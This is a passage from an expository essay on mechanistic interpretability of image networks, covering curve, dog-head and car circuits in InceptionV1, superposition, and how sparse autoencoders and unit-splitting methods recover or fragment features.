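A clean arc activates $e$ in the five cells with positive weights and gives 5. Stacking the same five pieces in the middle column puts only one of them on a positive weight, so the sum is 1. A wavy texture that activates both detectors in every cell gives 5 − 5 = 0. The positive weights make the unit sensitive to the arrangement of the pieces, and the negative weights stop it from responding to surfaces full of small curves.

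The negative weights may also explain why the units in mixed3b do not respond to curves that face the opposite way, while early curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to them.

The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve unit to the next. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. The symmetry makes the circuit much easier to understand, because a reader who understands the weights for one orientation more or less understands them for all the others.

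The earlier layers can be read in the same way, back to the pixels. Most units in the first layer respond either to a contrast between colours or to an edge at one angle, dark on one side and light on the other. Some units in the second layer add together edge detectors that differ only in which side is dark, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. Units in the third layer combine short edges placed end to end to detect lines and tiny curves. The fourth layer has the early curve detectors, and the fifth combines them with line detectors into the ten curve units.

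### A curve detector written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building the circuit themselves. They started with an empty network and wrote a small Python program to set about 50,000 parameters, connecting hundreds of units over five layers. The program followed the method they had read from InceptionV1 but did not copy its weights.

They then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. The handmade units responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture.

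*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) compares the project with explanation in biology, where researchers take a mechanism apart, find out what each component does and then combine what they have learned in a model. On this view, the close match indicates that the group divided the circuit up correctly. That conclusion needs other support, because a working copy shows only that the method can detect drawn curves, and two programs can give the same answers by different methods. The reason to think InceptionV1 uses this method is that the group first found it in InceptionV1's weights. The copy's weakness with colour and texture also shows where the group's account is incomplete, since the original's tolerance must depend on connections that the copy leaves out.

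The curve circuit passes the tests of presence, assembly and arrangement more convincingly than any evidence from labels could. It has detectors for the pieces of a curve, and the weights and the handmade copy both indicate that the network computes the curve from those pieces. The arc in the grid shows where the pieces belong. The circuit also meets the reuse half of the test of binding and reuse, since the same curve units feed later detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

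The curve unit doesn't solve the problem of binding, which is to determine whether parts belong to the same object. If the rim of a plate lines up with the edge of a shadow, the unit receives the same inputs as it would from a single curve. This is hardly an error in a curve detector, because the picture contains an arc either way, but it would be an error in an object detector. A curve is also an unusual whole because its parts are just shorter curves, so the method's success on curves doesn't guarantee that it works for eyes and wheels.

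### Circles from arcs

Some units in the layer mixed3a detect small circles and eyes. They take their strongest input from tiny curve detectors and a cruder circle detector in the previous layer.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, studied a similar case in AlexNet with more measurements. They examined unit 53 in the fourth convolutional layer, which responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs in many sizes and at many angles, and picked one that excited the unit strongly. They then ranked the connections by how much each contributed to the response to that arc, and kept only the most important.

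With only the remaining connections, the unit still responded to arcs of every size at the chosen angle but no longer responded to arcs at other angles. Repeating the procedure for an arc at a second angle gave a different set of connections, which overlapped with the first set with an IoU below 0.1. The unit therefore detects different sides of a circle through largely separate connections. Right-angled corners lowered its response, also through separate connections for different angles, which would keep it from responding to squares as it does to circles.

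This is good evidence of assembly because Hamblin and colleagues removed connections and measured what was left, instead of judging the weights by eye. But a single arc excites the unit, so the unit adds up evidence for a circle without requiring a complete one.

### Two pathways for dog heads

About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are kinds of dog, so dog detectors are useful to a network trained on it. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers of InceptionV1. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, units in one pathway have negative weights to units in the other. Finally, a set of units takes positive input from both pathways and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

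The weight grids in this circuit also encode positions. One pair of units responds to a head together with a neck, and each unit has positive weights from its head detector only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights from the left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

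Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place in the picture. A toy version with full-strength inhibition is

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r),\qquad R=\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l),\qquad D=L+R$$

A simpler design would add the evidence without separating the cases: $J=l+r$.

| Picture | $l$ | $r$ | $D$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
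| Scrambled face that fits both equally well | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both designs recognise a dog whichever way it faces, but only $D$ rejects the scrambled face. Olah and colleagues therefore say the circuit has some of the properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the real network, the inhibition may not fully cancel the evidence, so a scrambled face might still produce some response.

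They stress that the network could have used a much less sophisticated method. A unit with equal weights for eyes, fur and snouts at every position would respond to any jumble of them, and therefore to heads facing either way. It might perform almost as well on ordinary photographs, where an eye and a snout close together nearly always belong to a properly arranged face. Such a unit would be toy unit B with a dog's parts instead of a car's. They were somewhat surprised that training had instead produced a network that responds to both poses because it has a layout for each.

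The circuit is less strict than the toy version in other ways. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the head also influence the later detectors directly, without going through the left and right pathways. These direct connections could behave much like a jumble detector, and the final response depends on both routes. Olah and colleagues also describe the geometry of the optimised picture for the pose-invariant unit as impossible, so whatever the earlier layers require, a picture with a layout that no dog has can excite the final unit strongly.

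In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) later found something similar in the same network, starting from dictionary features instead of units. Bozoukov removed the activity that best matched one feature, found what changed most in the next layer, and identified the feature closest to that change. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both led to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. This fits the idea that separate poses converge, but it is one example, and elsewhere the paper describes the mixed4c feature as responding to animals near the bottom of the picture. The paper also does not test whether the two poses inhibit each other.

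The dog-head circuit has detectors for parts, and its weights show that it assembles those parts and is sensitive to their arrangement, at least along the two pathways. It does not assign parts to individual dogs. If two dogs stand nose to nose, the same grid positions may collect an eye from one and a snout from the other, and the grid treats them like parts of a single face. The final unit also discards some structure that earlier layers detected, since its output does not distinguish left-facing heads from right-facing ones.

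### Windows above, wheels below

The car detector in mixed4c is the clearest case of a familiar object with familiar parts. It receives input from detectors for windows above and wheels below, and Hamblin and colleagues' summary adds a third input from a car-body detector.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, show the layout in a way that doesn't depend on picking out a few inputs by hand. At each cell $(i,j)$ of the filter, the car unit $k$ has one weight for every unit in the earlier layer. Together these weights define a direction, and feature visualisation can find the picture that excites it most:

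$$x^{*}_{ij}=\arg\max_x\;\sum_c W_{k,c}(i,j)\,a_c(x)$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is the response of earlier unit $c$ to picture $x$. Doing this for every cell gives a grid of small pictures. For the car unit, the grid broadly shows windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones. The method works less well where a cell has strong weights from several unrelated units, because one picture can't represent them all separately.

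Toy unit A was designed to have this arrangement. The weights encode that a car's windows are above its wheels. That answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about arrows between units, since these arrows encode where a part goes as well as which part it is. But the output is still a single number, as in unit A.

How strictly the unit requires the layout depends on the weights in the "wrong" cells, so it could fall anywhere between A and B. The grid of small pictures shows what dominates each cell, which is not enough to predict the unit's response to an upside-down car. Measuring that response would be a direct check.

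Like any layout stored in a filter, this one is fixed relative to the image rather than the car, so it doesn't match a car lying on its side. The network could add units for other views, as it does for left-facing and right-facing dogs, but it would then store the relation between wheel and window several times.

Like the toy unit, the car detector doesn't solve binding, because its filter doesn't distinguish the car's own wheel from a truck's wheel in the same place. It is also an open question whether InceptionV1 reuses its wheel units for other objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found units in AlexNet that respond to the wheels of both cars and bicycles, but the connection from a wheel unit to a car unit in InceptionV1 doesn't show what else the wheel unit feeds. In the layer after mixed4c, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several units that respond mainly to other things,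 particularly dogs, which makes the circuit harder to follow beyond that point.

### The ReLU in the middle

Many of the grids in these articles are not weights that the network contains. The curve units belong to a branch of InceptionV1 with two steps. In the first, a 1 × 1 convolution combines the incoming units at each position into a smaller number of channels, known as a bottleneck. In the second, a 5 × 5 convolution combines these channels across positions. To get a single grid from an early curve unit to a later one, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights:

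$$W_{k,c}(i,j)=\sum_m V_{k,m}(i,j)\,U_{m,c}$$

where $U_{m,c}$ is the weight from input unit $c$ to bottleneck channel $m$, and $V_{k,m}(i,j)$ is the weight from that channel to the curve unit. The result would describe the connection exactly if nothing happened between the two steps. In fact there is a ReLU between them, and the calculation ignores it.

This can hide a real influence. Voss and colleagues give the example of boundary detectors, which respond to a change from coarse to fine detail in either direction. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the amounts of fine detail on the two sides of a boundary. In simplified form, the computation is

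$$P=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2),\qquad Q=\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2-f_1),\qquad \text{boundary}=P+Q$$

When only one side has fine detail, $f_1=1$ and $f_2=0$, and the boundary unit outputs 1. But multiplying out the weights gives $f_1$ a total weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the same for $f_2$, so the boundary unit appears not to depend on fine detail at all. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in unit 3b:345. A unit two layers earlier strongly affects the units that feed 3b:345, but the multiplied-out weights from that earlier unit to 3b:345 are nearly zero.

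The opposite mistake is also possible, because multiplied-out weights can suggest a connection that has no effect. Suppose a bottleneck channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel}-2)$ and the wheel unit never exceeds 1. The channel is always 0, so the wheel unit has no effect on the car unit, even though the multiplied-out weight between them is positive.

Voss and colleagues suggest remedies such as calculating the influence for particular images, where the active ReLUs are known. The handmade network provides another check on the curve detectors, because the curve-detecting method still worked when the group ran it in an actual network. The group made no such copy of the car detector, so its layout is less certain.

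### Thousands of small weights

A diagram of a circuit shows a few strong connections and leaves out the rest. Olah and colleagues report no sign of a second cause for the curve detectors' responses, but they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. Voss and colleagues likewise describe a long tail of small weights that is impractical to examine, and they do not know how much of the explanation it contains.

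Many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. Suppose a unit has 25 weights of size 1 and 10,000 of size 0.02, and every input equals 1. The large weights contribute 25. If the small ones have random signs, their total is typically around $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$, which is small enough to neglect. If they all have the same sign, it is 200. Whether the small weights are noise or account for most of the computation depends on how they and their inputs vary together, which can't be judged from the size of individual weights.

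Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies the choice of those few connections in the car circuit, and how much of the car unit's behaviour the simplified circuit preserves. They also point out that explaining a car detector by the wheel, window and body detectors in the layer before it leaves those detectors unexplained.

Their pruning method measures how serious the first of these concerns is. For a chosen unit, it removes the connections that matter least and compares the unit's responses to 2,000 pictures before and after. They applied it to all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of an AlexNet that they had trained to keep many of its weights small. With half of the relevant connections removed, every unit's responses still correlated above 0.99 with the originals. With more severe pruning, some units' responses stayed close to the originals while others quickly diverged,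 so a circuit diagram with few connections can be accurate for some units but misleading for others in the same network.

Unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer is one of the units that held up well. Just 13 of the 12,864 grids of weights leading to it were enough to reproduce its responses closely. The resulting diagram runs back to the pixels, and its strongest path detects a magenta dot to the right of centre. The unit's optimised picture had suggested something far more complicated. This is encouraging for the search for simple circuits, but less so for naming units by their optimised pictures, which the reading of the dog and car circuits depends on.

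Later work on language models suggests that the small weights are a bigger problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that arise because a network packs many features into the same units. These connections may serve no purpose of their own. The three regard them as a central obstacle to describing what a circuit does in general, rather than on one example. The descriptions of the curve, dog and car circuits are all general in this sense.

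### A detector for cars or for what cars look like

When the Circuits articles appeared, several studies had suggested that image networks respond mostly to texture and other local patterns. If so, a "dog-head detector" might only detect a kind of fur common on dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers have no clear way to express the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". The two can respond almost identically to photographs.

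The photographs that most strongly activate unit 4b:409 show dog heads, but Olah's slides raise the possibility that it might be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a special texture of fur. As evidence against this, they show the unit's optimised picture, which contains a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure. This is reasonable evidence, but such pictures can mislead. A unit in mixed4a looked like a dog-head detector until more varied pictures pointed to fur.

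The weights are better evidence that these units don't just detect textures that happen to occur with dogs or cars. A unit that responded to fur wherever it appeared would have roughly equal weights in every cell of its grid, because a texture has no top or bottom. But the head-and-neck units have positive weights on one side only, and the car unit has different inputs at the top and bottom.

That reply doesn't exclude every version of the sceptics' view. The window unit might respond to any dark, shiny surface and the wheel unit to any dark, rounded patch. The car unit would then detect one texture above another rather than an arrangement of parts. The published case for the car detector starts from units already labelled "wheel" and "window", so it doesn't rule this out. Doing so would require testing those units as thoroughly as the group tested the curve units, or tracing their circuits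 back to the pixels, as the group did for the curve circuit.

Another worry is that researchers can recognise only the circuits they expected to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, answers this with a family of units that nobody had predicted, though they are simple to describe in hindsight. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or blurred detail on the other. They appear to help the network find the edges of objects against an out-of-focus background.

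### The same circuits in other networks

Olah and colleagues propose that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, a claim they call universality. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and they show curve and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They also found a couple of these low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. All of these networks are convolutional, and researchers looked for curve detectors in transformers later.

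They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal. It concerns a couple of simple features, and they leave open whether those are typical. It is also mostly about features rather than circuits. To show that a circuit recurs, a researcher would have to find matching units over several layers of two networks and then show that the weights between them have the same structure. Correlated responses can't establish this or refute the sceptics, because a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another could respond to much the same photographs.

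The circle unit in AlexNet comes closest to such a comparison. It depends on separate connections for separate arcs, and the small circle detectors in InceptionV1 also combine curves. But Hamblin and colleagues did not compare the two networks' weights, and a circle is so simple that there may be few other ways to detect one. Even a rough match would be more surprising for heads and cars, since a network could detect them from their parts regardless of how the parts are arranged.

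Some neurons in the visual cortex of macaques respond selectively to curves, but researchers already suspected this before anyone examined InceptionV1. It would be more impressive to find a feature in a model first and then in brains, and some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be such a case. *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*, from Neuroscience News, has since reported that mice have visual neurons that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency between two parts of a scene. These neurons respond to patterns similar to those that activate the high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. It is harder to find out whether the connections behind them are also similar, because researchers can't look up the weights in a mouse's brain as they can in a model.

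## Units with several meanings, and sparse features as a remedy

Polysemantic units are a major obstacle to reading circuits from weights. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues argue that it isn't detecting some subtle feature these share, because the pictures optimised to excite it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Other units that look polysemantic might have a common theme that people fail to notice, like the rails unit in Mu and Andreas's study. Even so, Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the units in their sample polysemantic.

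The car feature in InceptionV1 has a dedicated unit in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads it over units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixing serves a purpose, because the network had a clean car unit before it mixed the feature with others. If it had never separated cars from dogs, the mixture might just mean that it detects both by the same steps.

### What mixed units do to a circuit diagram

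A weight applies no matter what activates the earlier unit. If that unit has five meanings and the later unit has five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't consider them one at a time. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later car unit would make sense for car fronts, but cat faces and cat legs would also excite the car unit through the same weight. Weights from other units would have to cancel this unwanted effect, so the connection can't be interpreted alone.

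The spread of the car feature creates a different problem. Suppose that one unit responds to terriers and another to beagles, and that a car excites both. A terrier then gives the responses (1, 0), a beagle (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). A later unit for taxis can pick out the car:

$$\text{taxi}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1)$$

This is 1 for a car and 0 for either dog. Two units now represent three features, and the scheme fails only where a terrier and a beagle appear at the same place, because together they also give (1, 1). But a diagram of the circuit would show a terrier unit and a beagle unit exciting a taxi unit, which would wrongly suggest that dogs are parts of taxis.

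Connections between units are therefore unreliable evidence that a circuit assembles wholes from parts. A connection from a "dog" unit may carry information about cars, and a connection from a "wheel" unit may matter only for something else the unit responds to.

### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues call this kind of storage superposition, and suggest that it lets a network use fewer units for some features and keep the rest for more important tasks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

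$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. With three features and two dimensions, there is no room for three directions at right angles, but there is room for three at 120 degrees:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

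Let $b$ be zero. If only the first feature is active, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 0, which recovers the input exactly. If the first two are active together, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the output is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is 0, 0, 0. One feature's effect on the reading of another is called interference.

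Whether the extra storage is worth the interference depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then more than one is active in only about 5% of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57%. The trained networks with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were active often, and stored extra ones when activity was rare. Versions without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

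The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a unit responds to unrelated things, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. A network with as many units as features can still mix them if the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the units. This was true of the rotated wheel and window units in the discussion of network dissection, and rotating them back would restore a unit that responds only to wheels. Superposition can't be undone this way, because no rotation can give each of three features its own unit when there are only two units.

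### Which parts would share a unit?

The toy model's arithmetic suggests a prediction about object parts, though this is an inference and not a measurement. A car's wheels, windows and doors usually occur together. If a network stored those three features at 120 degrees, they would cancel when a complete car appeared, and each would read as 0. Wheels, beaks and guitar necks rarely occur together, so they would seldom interfere if stored this way. Training should therefore store parts of different objects together. A polysemantic unit would then tend to respond to unrelated parts, and a list of its meanings would not describe how any object is built.

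Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reason the same way in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They expect superposition mainly between concepts that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror.

Unit 4e:55 only partly fits the prediction. Cats and car fronts seldom appear in the same picture, as predicted, but a cat's face and legs often do. Position may partly explain this exception, because features stored in the same units interfere only if they are active at the same position, and a face and a leg usually occupy different positions, as do a window and a wheel. The prediction should therefore be more reliable in late layers, where the activations at one position can reflect most of an object. But mixed4e is already a fairly late layer, so this explanation of the unit's cat parts is not entirely convincing.

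There is also evidence that interference can help. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that networks can arrange correlated features so that they strengthen one another. Suppose that the directions for wheels and windows are 60 degrees apart, so that each feature adds 0.5 to the other's reading, and that 0.5 is subtracted from each reading before the ReLU. A wheel alone gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for wheels and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for windows, so it doesn't produce a false window. When both are present, each reading rises to 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.

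If image networks did this, the parts of one object would lie close together and the prediction would be wrong. Prieto and colleagues worked with text, represented as lists of which words occur, so their result doesn't settle how image networks store parts, but it does mean the prediction needs testing before anyone uses it to interpret a unit.

### Rebuilding activity from a short list

If the units are a poor guide to the features, researchers have to search for other directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, like the one that found the missing curve detectors. For each activation vector $x$ in a layer, it produces a long list of numbers $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and uses them to rebuild $x$ from learned directions $d_i$:

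$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The directions form a dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has units. Training adjusts both the entries and the rule for activating them so as to reduce

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector and each $d_i$ has length 1. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so that a few entries have to account for each vector. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of entries to be active at once.

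The two dog units show how a sparse dictionary can recover a feature that has no unit of its own. A car gives the responses (1, 1). A dictionary with entries for terriers and beagles can rebuild this exactly by activating both, for a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points along (1, 1) can do the same with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The single entry has a smaller sparsity penalty, so if cars are common enough, training will favour a car entry even though neither unit is a car unit.

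### Sparse features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the activations they reconstructed. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image, favoring positions where the network was strongly active because most positions show background.

The curve detectors were a good test case because researchers already knew a lot about them. Gorton tested the dictionary entries on drawn curves like those Cammarata had used on the units. Some entries responded much as known curve units did, and others filled the gaps between those units. The drawings were not used to train the dictionary, and the gaps were known in advance, so the result is hard to dismiss as a chance interpretation of a few photographs.

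Other units separated into simpler features. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, and its response split into a general boundary feature and a feature for fur boundaries at the same orientation. The dictionary divided unit 359, one of the double-curve units, into two single-curve features but also kept a feature for the double curve.

Gorton suspected that this leftover was a fault and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the strongest response of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. The result supports Gorton's suspicion, but also shows that the choice of penalty affects how a unit appears to divide. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not attempt a systematic survey.

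Gorton later wrote a blog post on the late layer mixed5b. Bozoukov reports that Gorton found interpretable features in polysemantic units there and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. The original Circuits project had made less progress in the later layers because they contain so many polysemantic units, so tracing a circuit between features at that depth extends the method.

Bozoukov's own circuit lies between these two, in the mixed4 layers. The autoencoders allowed 32 active entries at a time and used the same weights for encoding and decoding, so that fewer entries would stay permanently inactive. In some ordinary sparse autoencoders, up to 90% of the entries are never used. The circuit joins left-facing and right-facing animals in an animal-face feature, then continues to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs.

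The last step doesn't look like assembling an object from its parts, because a leg doesn't contain a face. A face might help the model detect legs by making it more likely that the picture shows a dog. Bozoukov's method finds what changes most when a feature's activity is removed, but not why it changes. So a path between two sparse features can be real without leading from a part to its whole.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

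Another approach keeps the unit and separates its meanings by looking one layer back. If 4e:55 responds to a cat's face because of whiskers and to a car because of chrome, different earlier units should be responsible in the two cases. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, take the 100 pictures that most excite a unit and calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributes to the response:

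$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_k$ is the response of the unit under study and $a_i$ is that of the earlier unit. A clustering method then groups pictures with similar lists of contributions. In a ResNet-50, this split one unit's pictures into lipsticks and boars.

Comparing what contributed to a unit's response avoids a problem with comparing all the activity in the layer. One ResNet unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, and the pictures that excite it may also contain boats or airplanes. These objects change the layer's overall activity even though the unit does not respond to them, so two similar cases can look different. Across the units of a ResNet-101, groups based on contributions were more coherent than groups based on activity, but Dreyer and colleagues measured coherence with CLIP and did not ask people to judge the groups.

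PURE sorts pictures without changing the network, whereas Hesse and colleagues divided the unit itself. Unit 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. They built one new unit without the inputs that contributed mainly to the cauliflower response, and another without those that contributed mainly to the clock response. A third unit corrects for the inputs the first two share, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the units they split in that layer, each new unit responded to its own class at 114% or 125% of the original strength, and its average response to the other class was slightly negative.

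Their method needs class labels to tell the meanings apart. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do without labels and divide every incoming weight among the new subunits so that the shares add up to the original:

$$\sum_{c} w_j^{(c)}=W_j$$

Suppose a unit adds up whiskers, fur, chrome, headlights and edges, each with a weight of 1. It can be split into a cat subunit, which takes whiskers and fur, and a car subunit, which takes chrome and headlights, with the edge weight shared equally. A picture with whiskers, fur and edges then gives 2.5 in the cat subunit and 0.5 in the car subunit, which add up to the original unit's output of 3. On DINOv2, the subunits scored 64.9 for the coherence of their strongest examples, compared with 36.2 for the original units and 56.9 for the best sparse autoencoder. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas replacing the activations with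 a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions lowered it to between 77.6% and 82.9% in most cases.

All three methods assume that a unit's different meanings come from different inputs and that each meaning comes from similar inputs. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 violates the second assumption, because left-facing and right-facing heads reach its final units through separate pathways. A method that groups pictures by the unit's inputs could report two meanings for a unit that detects one kind of object in two poses.

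The car feature, which is spread across dog units, poses the opposite problem. DUNE divides each unit separately, so it might find a car subunit in each of these dog units without merging them into one feature. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that subunits of different units can duplicate a concept. Such methods are better suited to identifying what a polysemantic unit combines than to counting the features in a layer.

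### How a wheel feature can disappear

The sparsity penalty that recovers a car feature from two dog units can also hide a feature for a part. Suppose that a vision transformer has separate directions for "wheel", "car" and "bicycle", all at right angles. A patch on a car's wheel activates "wheel" and "car", and a patch on a bicycle's wheel activates "wheel" and "bicycle". This arrangement would represent part-whole structure well, because both vehicles share the same wheel feature.

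A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the patch on the car's wheel exactly by activating "wheel" and "car", with a sparsity penalty of 2, or a single "car wheel" entry, with a penalty of 1.41. The lower penalty favors the single entry. If only car wheels are common enough to get their own entry, the general "wheel" entry remains but does not activate on cars. Researchers call this absorption. If the dictionary has room for more entries, it may also have one for bicycle wheels, one for pram wheels and so on, until no general wheel entry is left. This is called feature splitting. In both cases, the network passes the reuse half of the binding-and-reuse test, but its dictionary makes it appear to fail.

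The autoencoder cannot distinguish the two cases from the activations alone. In the dog example, (1, 1) was a single feature spread over two units, whereas here it is two features that occur together. Because the activations and the penalty are the same, the result is a merged entry both times, which is correct only in the dog example.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested how flat dictionaries represent concepts arranged in levels. They made artificial data from 11 general concepts and nine specific ones, with three specific concepts under each of three general ones. Two common kinds of sparse autoencoder absorbed specific concepts into general ones and lost the distinction between levels. A third kind, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level.

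Their own version activates one entry at a time. It finds the entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the best match to what remains. On the artificial data it recovered both kinds of relation, unless concepts on the same level were very similar. In the vehicle example, subtracting "car" from a patch on a car's wheel, or "bicycle" from a patch on a bicycle's wheel, would leave "wheel". But the hierarchy in the experiment ran from general to specific concepts, and a wheel is a part of a car, not a kind of car. It is therefore unclear whether the method recovers parts in real networks.

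Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Bağcı and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary three times on the same DINOv2 activations, with different random starting weights, and matched the directions between runs. The most consistent sparse autoencoder, a version designed for stability, had an average similarity of 86.9%. The subunits from their own method, DUNE, reached 91.7%, but the comparison is not quite even because DUNE has no random starting weights to vary. A dictionary entry that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the network has the corresponding feature.

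### Patches that belong together

An ordinary sparse autoencoder also ignores where patches are. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that its training objective adds up a separate cost for each patch:

$$\sum_{i}\Big(\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(h_i)\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector of patch $i$. Shuffling the patches changes the order of the terms but not their sum. The objective therefore has no reason to prefer one entry that covers a whole staircase over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. In practice, activation maps often have holes, and different entries account for neighbouring patches of the same region.

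This can do harm because patches are not independent. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of patches from elsewhere in the image. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones in every layer.

Mencattini and colleagues' alternative divides the description of each patch into two parts. One comes from the patch's neighbours and favours entries they share, and the other covers the rest, such as boundaries and small objects. They compared it with four standard sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, using scenes in which people had outlined the objects, and all four versions improved. With the version that allows a fixed number of active entries, the score for how well the best entry detected each class rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 matches a detector trained directly on the labels. A measure of how well entries matched the outlined regions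 rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

The method encourages smooth maps, so the second measure partly checks whether it works as intended. The detection score is better evidence that ordinary sparse autoencoders had broken up concepts, because people drew the outlines independently of the method.

Despite this gain, the new method rebuilt the activations less accurately than the standard one, especially for patterns that change sharply from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues regard these patterns as less important for concepts, which usually extend over a region. That seems reasonable for grass and ceilings, but a distant car's wheel may fit in a single patch. The second part of the description is meant to handle such cases, and checking how well it does so would require outlines of parts.

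### Does the feature belong to the model or to the dictionary?

These faults make it hard to know what to conclude from finding, or not finding, a "wheel" entry in a dictionary. Accurate reconstruction doesn't resolve this, because a "wheel" entry plus a "car" entry can reconstruct the same vector as well as a single "car wheel" entry. Mencattini and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, for a given number of active entries, the most accurate dictionary can have entries that mix several concepts.

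How the rest of the network uses the activity is more informative. Suppose a later bicycle unit has incoming weights $v$. It receives input $v\cdot d_{\text{wheel}}$ from the wheel direction and $v\cdot d_{\text{car}}$ from the car direction. If the first is positive and the second is zero or negative, the later layer treats wheels and cars separately, whatever the dictionary contains. If every later unit gave the two directions the same weight, there would be little reason to say the network distinguishes them at that point.

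Superposition complicates even this check. In the triangle of three features, a unit that reads the first direction also gives each of the other two a weight of −0.5, although these connections serve no purpose. The note on interference weights by Olah and colleagues is about such connections, which can appear even when the dictionary is correct. A single weight of the right sign is therefore not enough, and the effect must also appear when the features are active.

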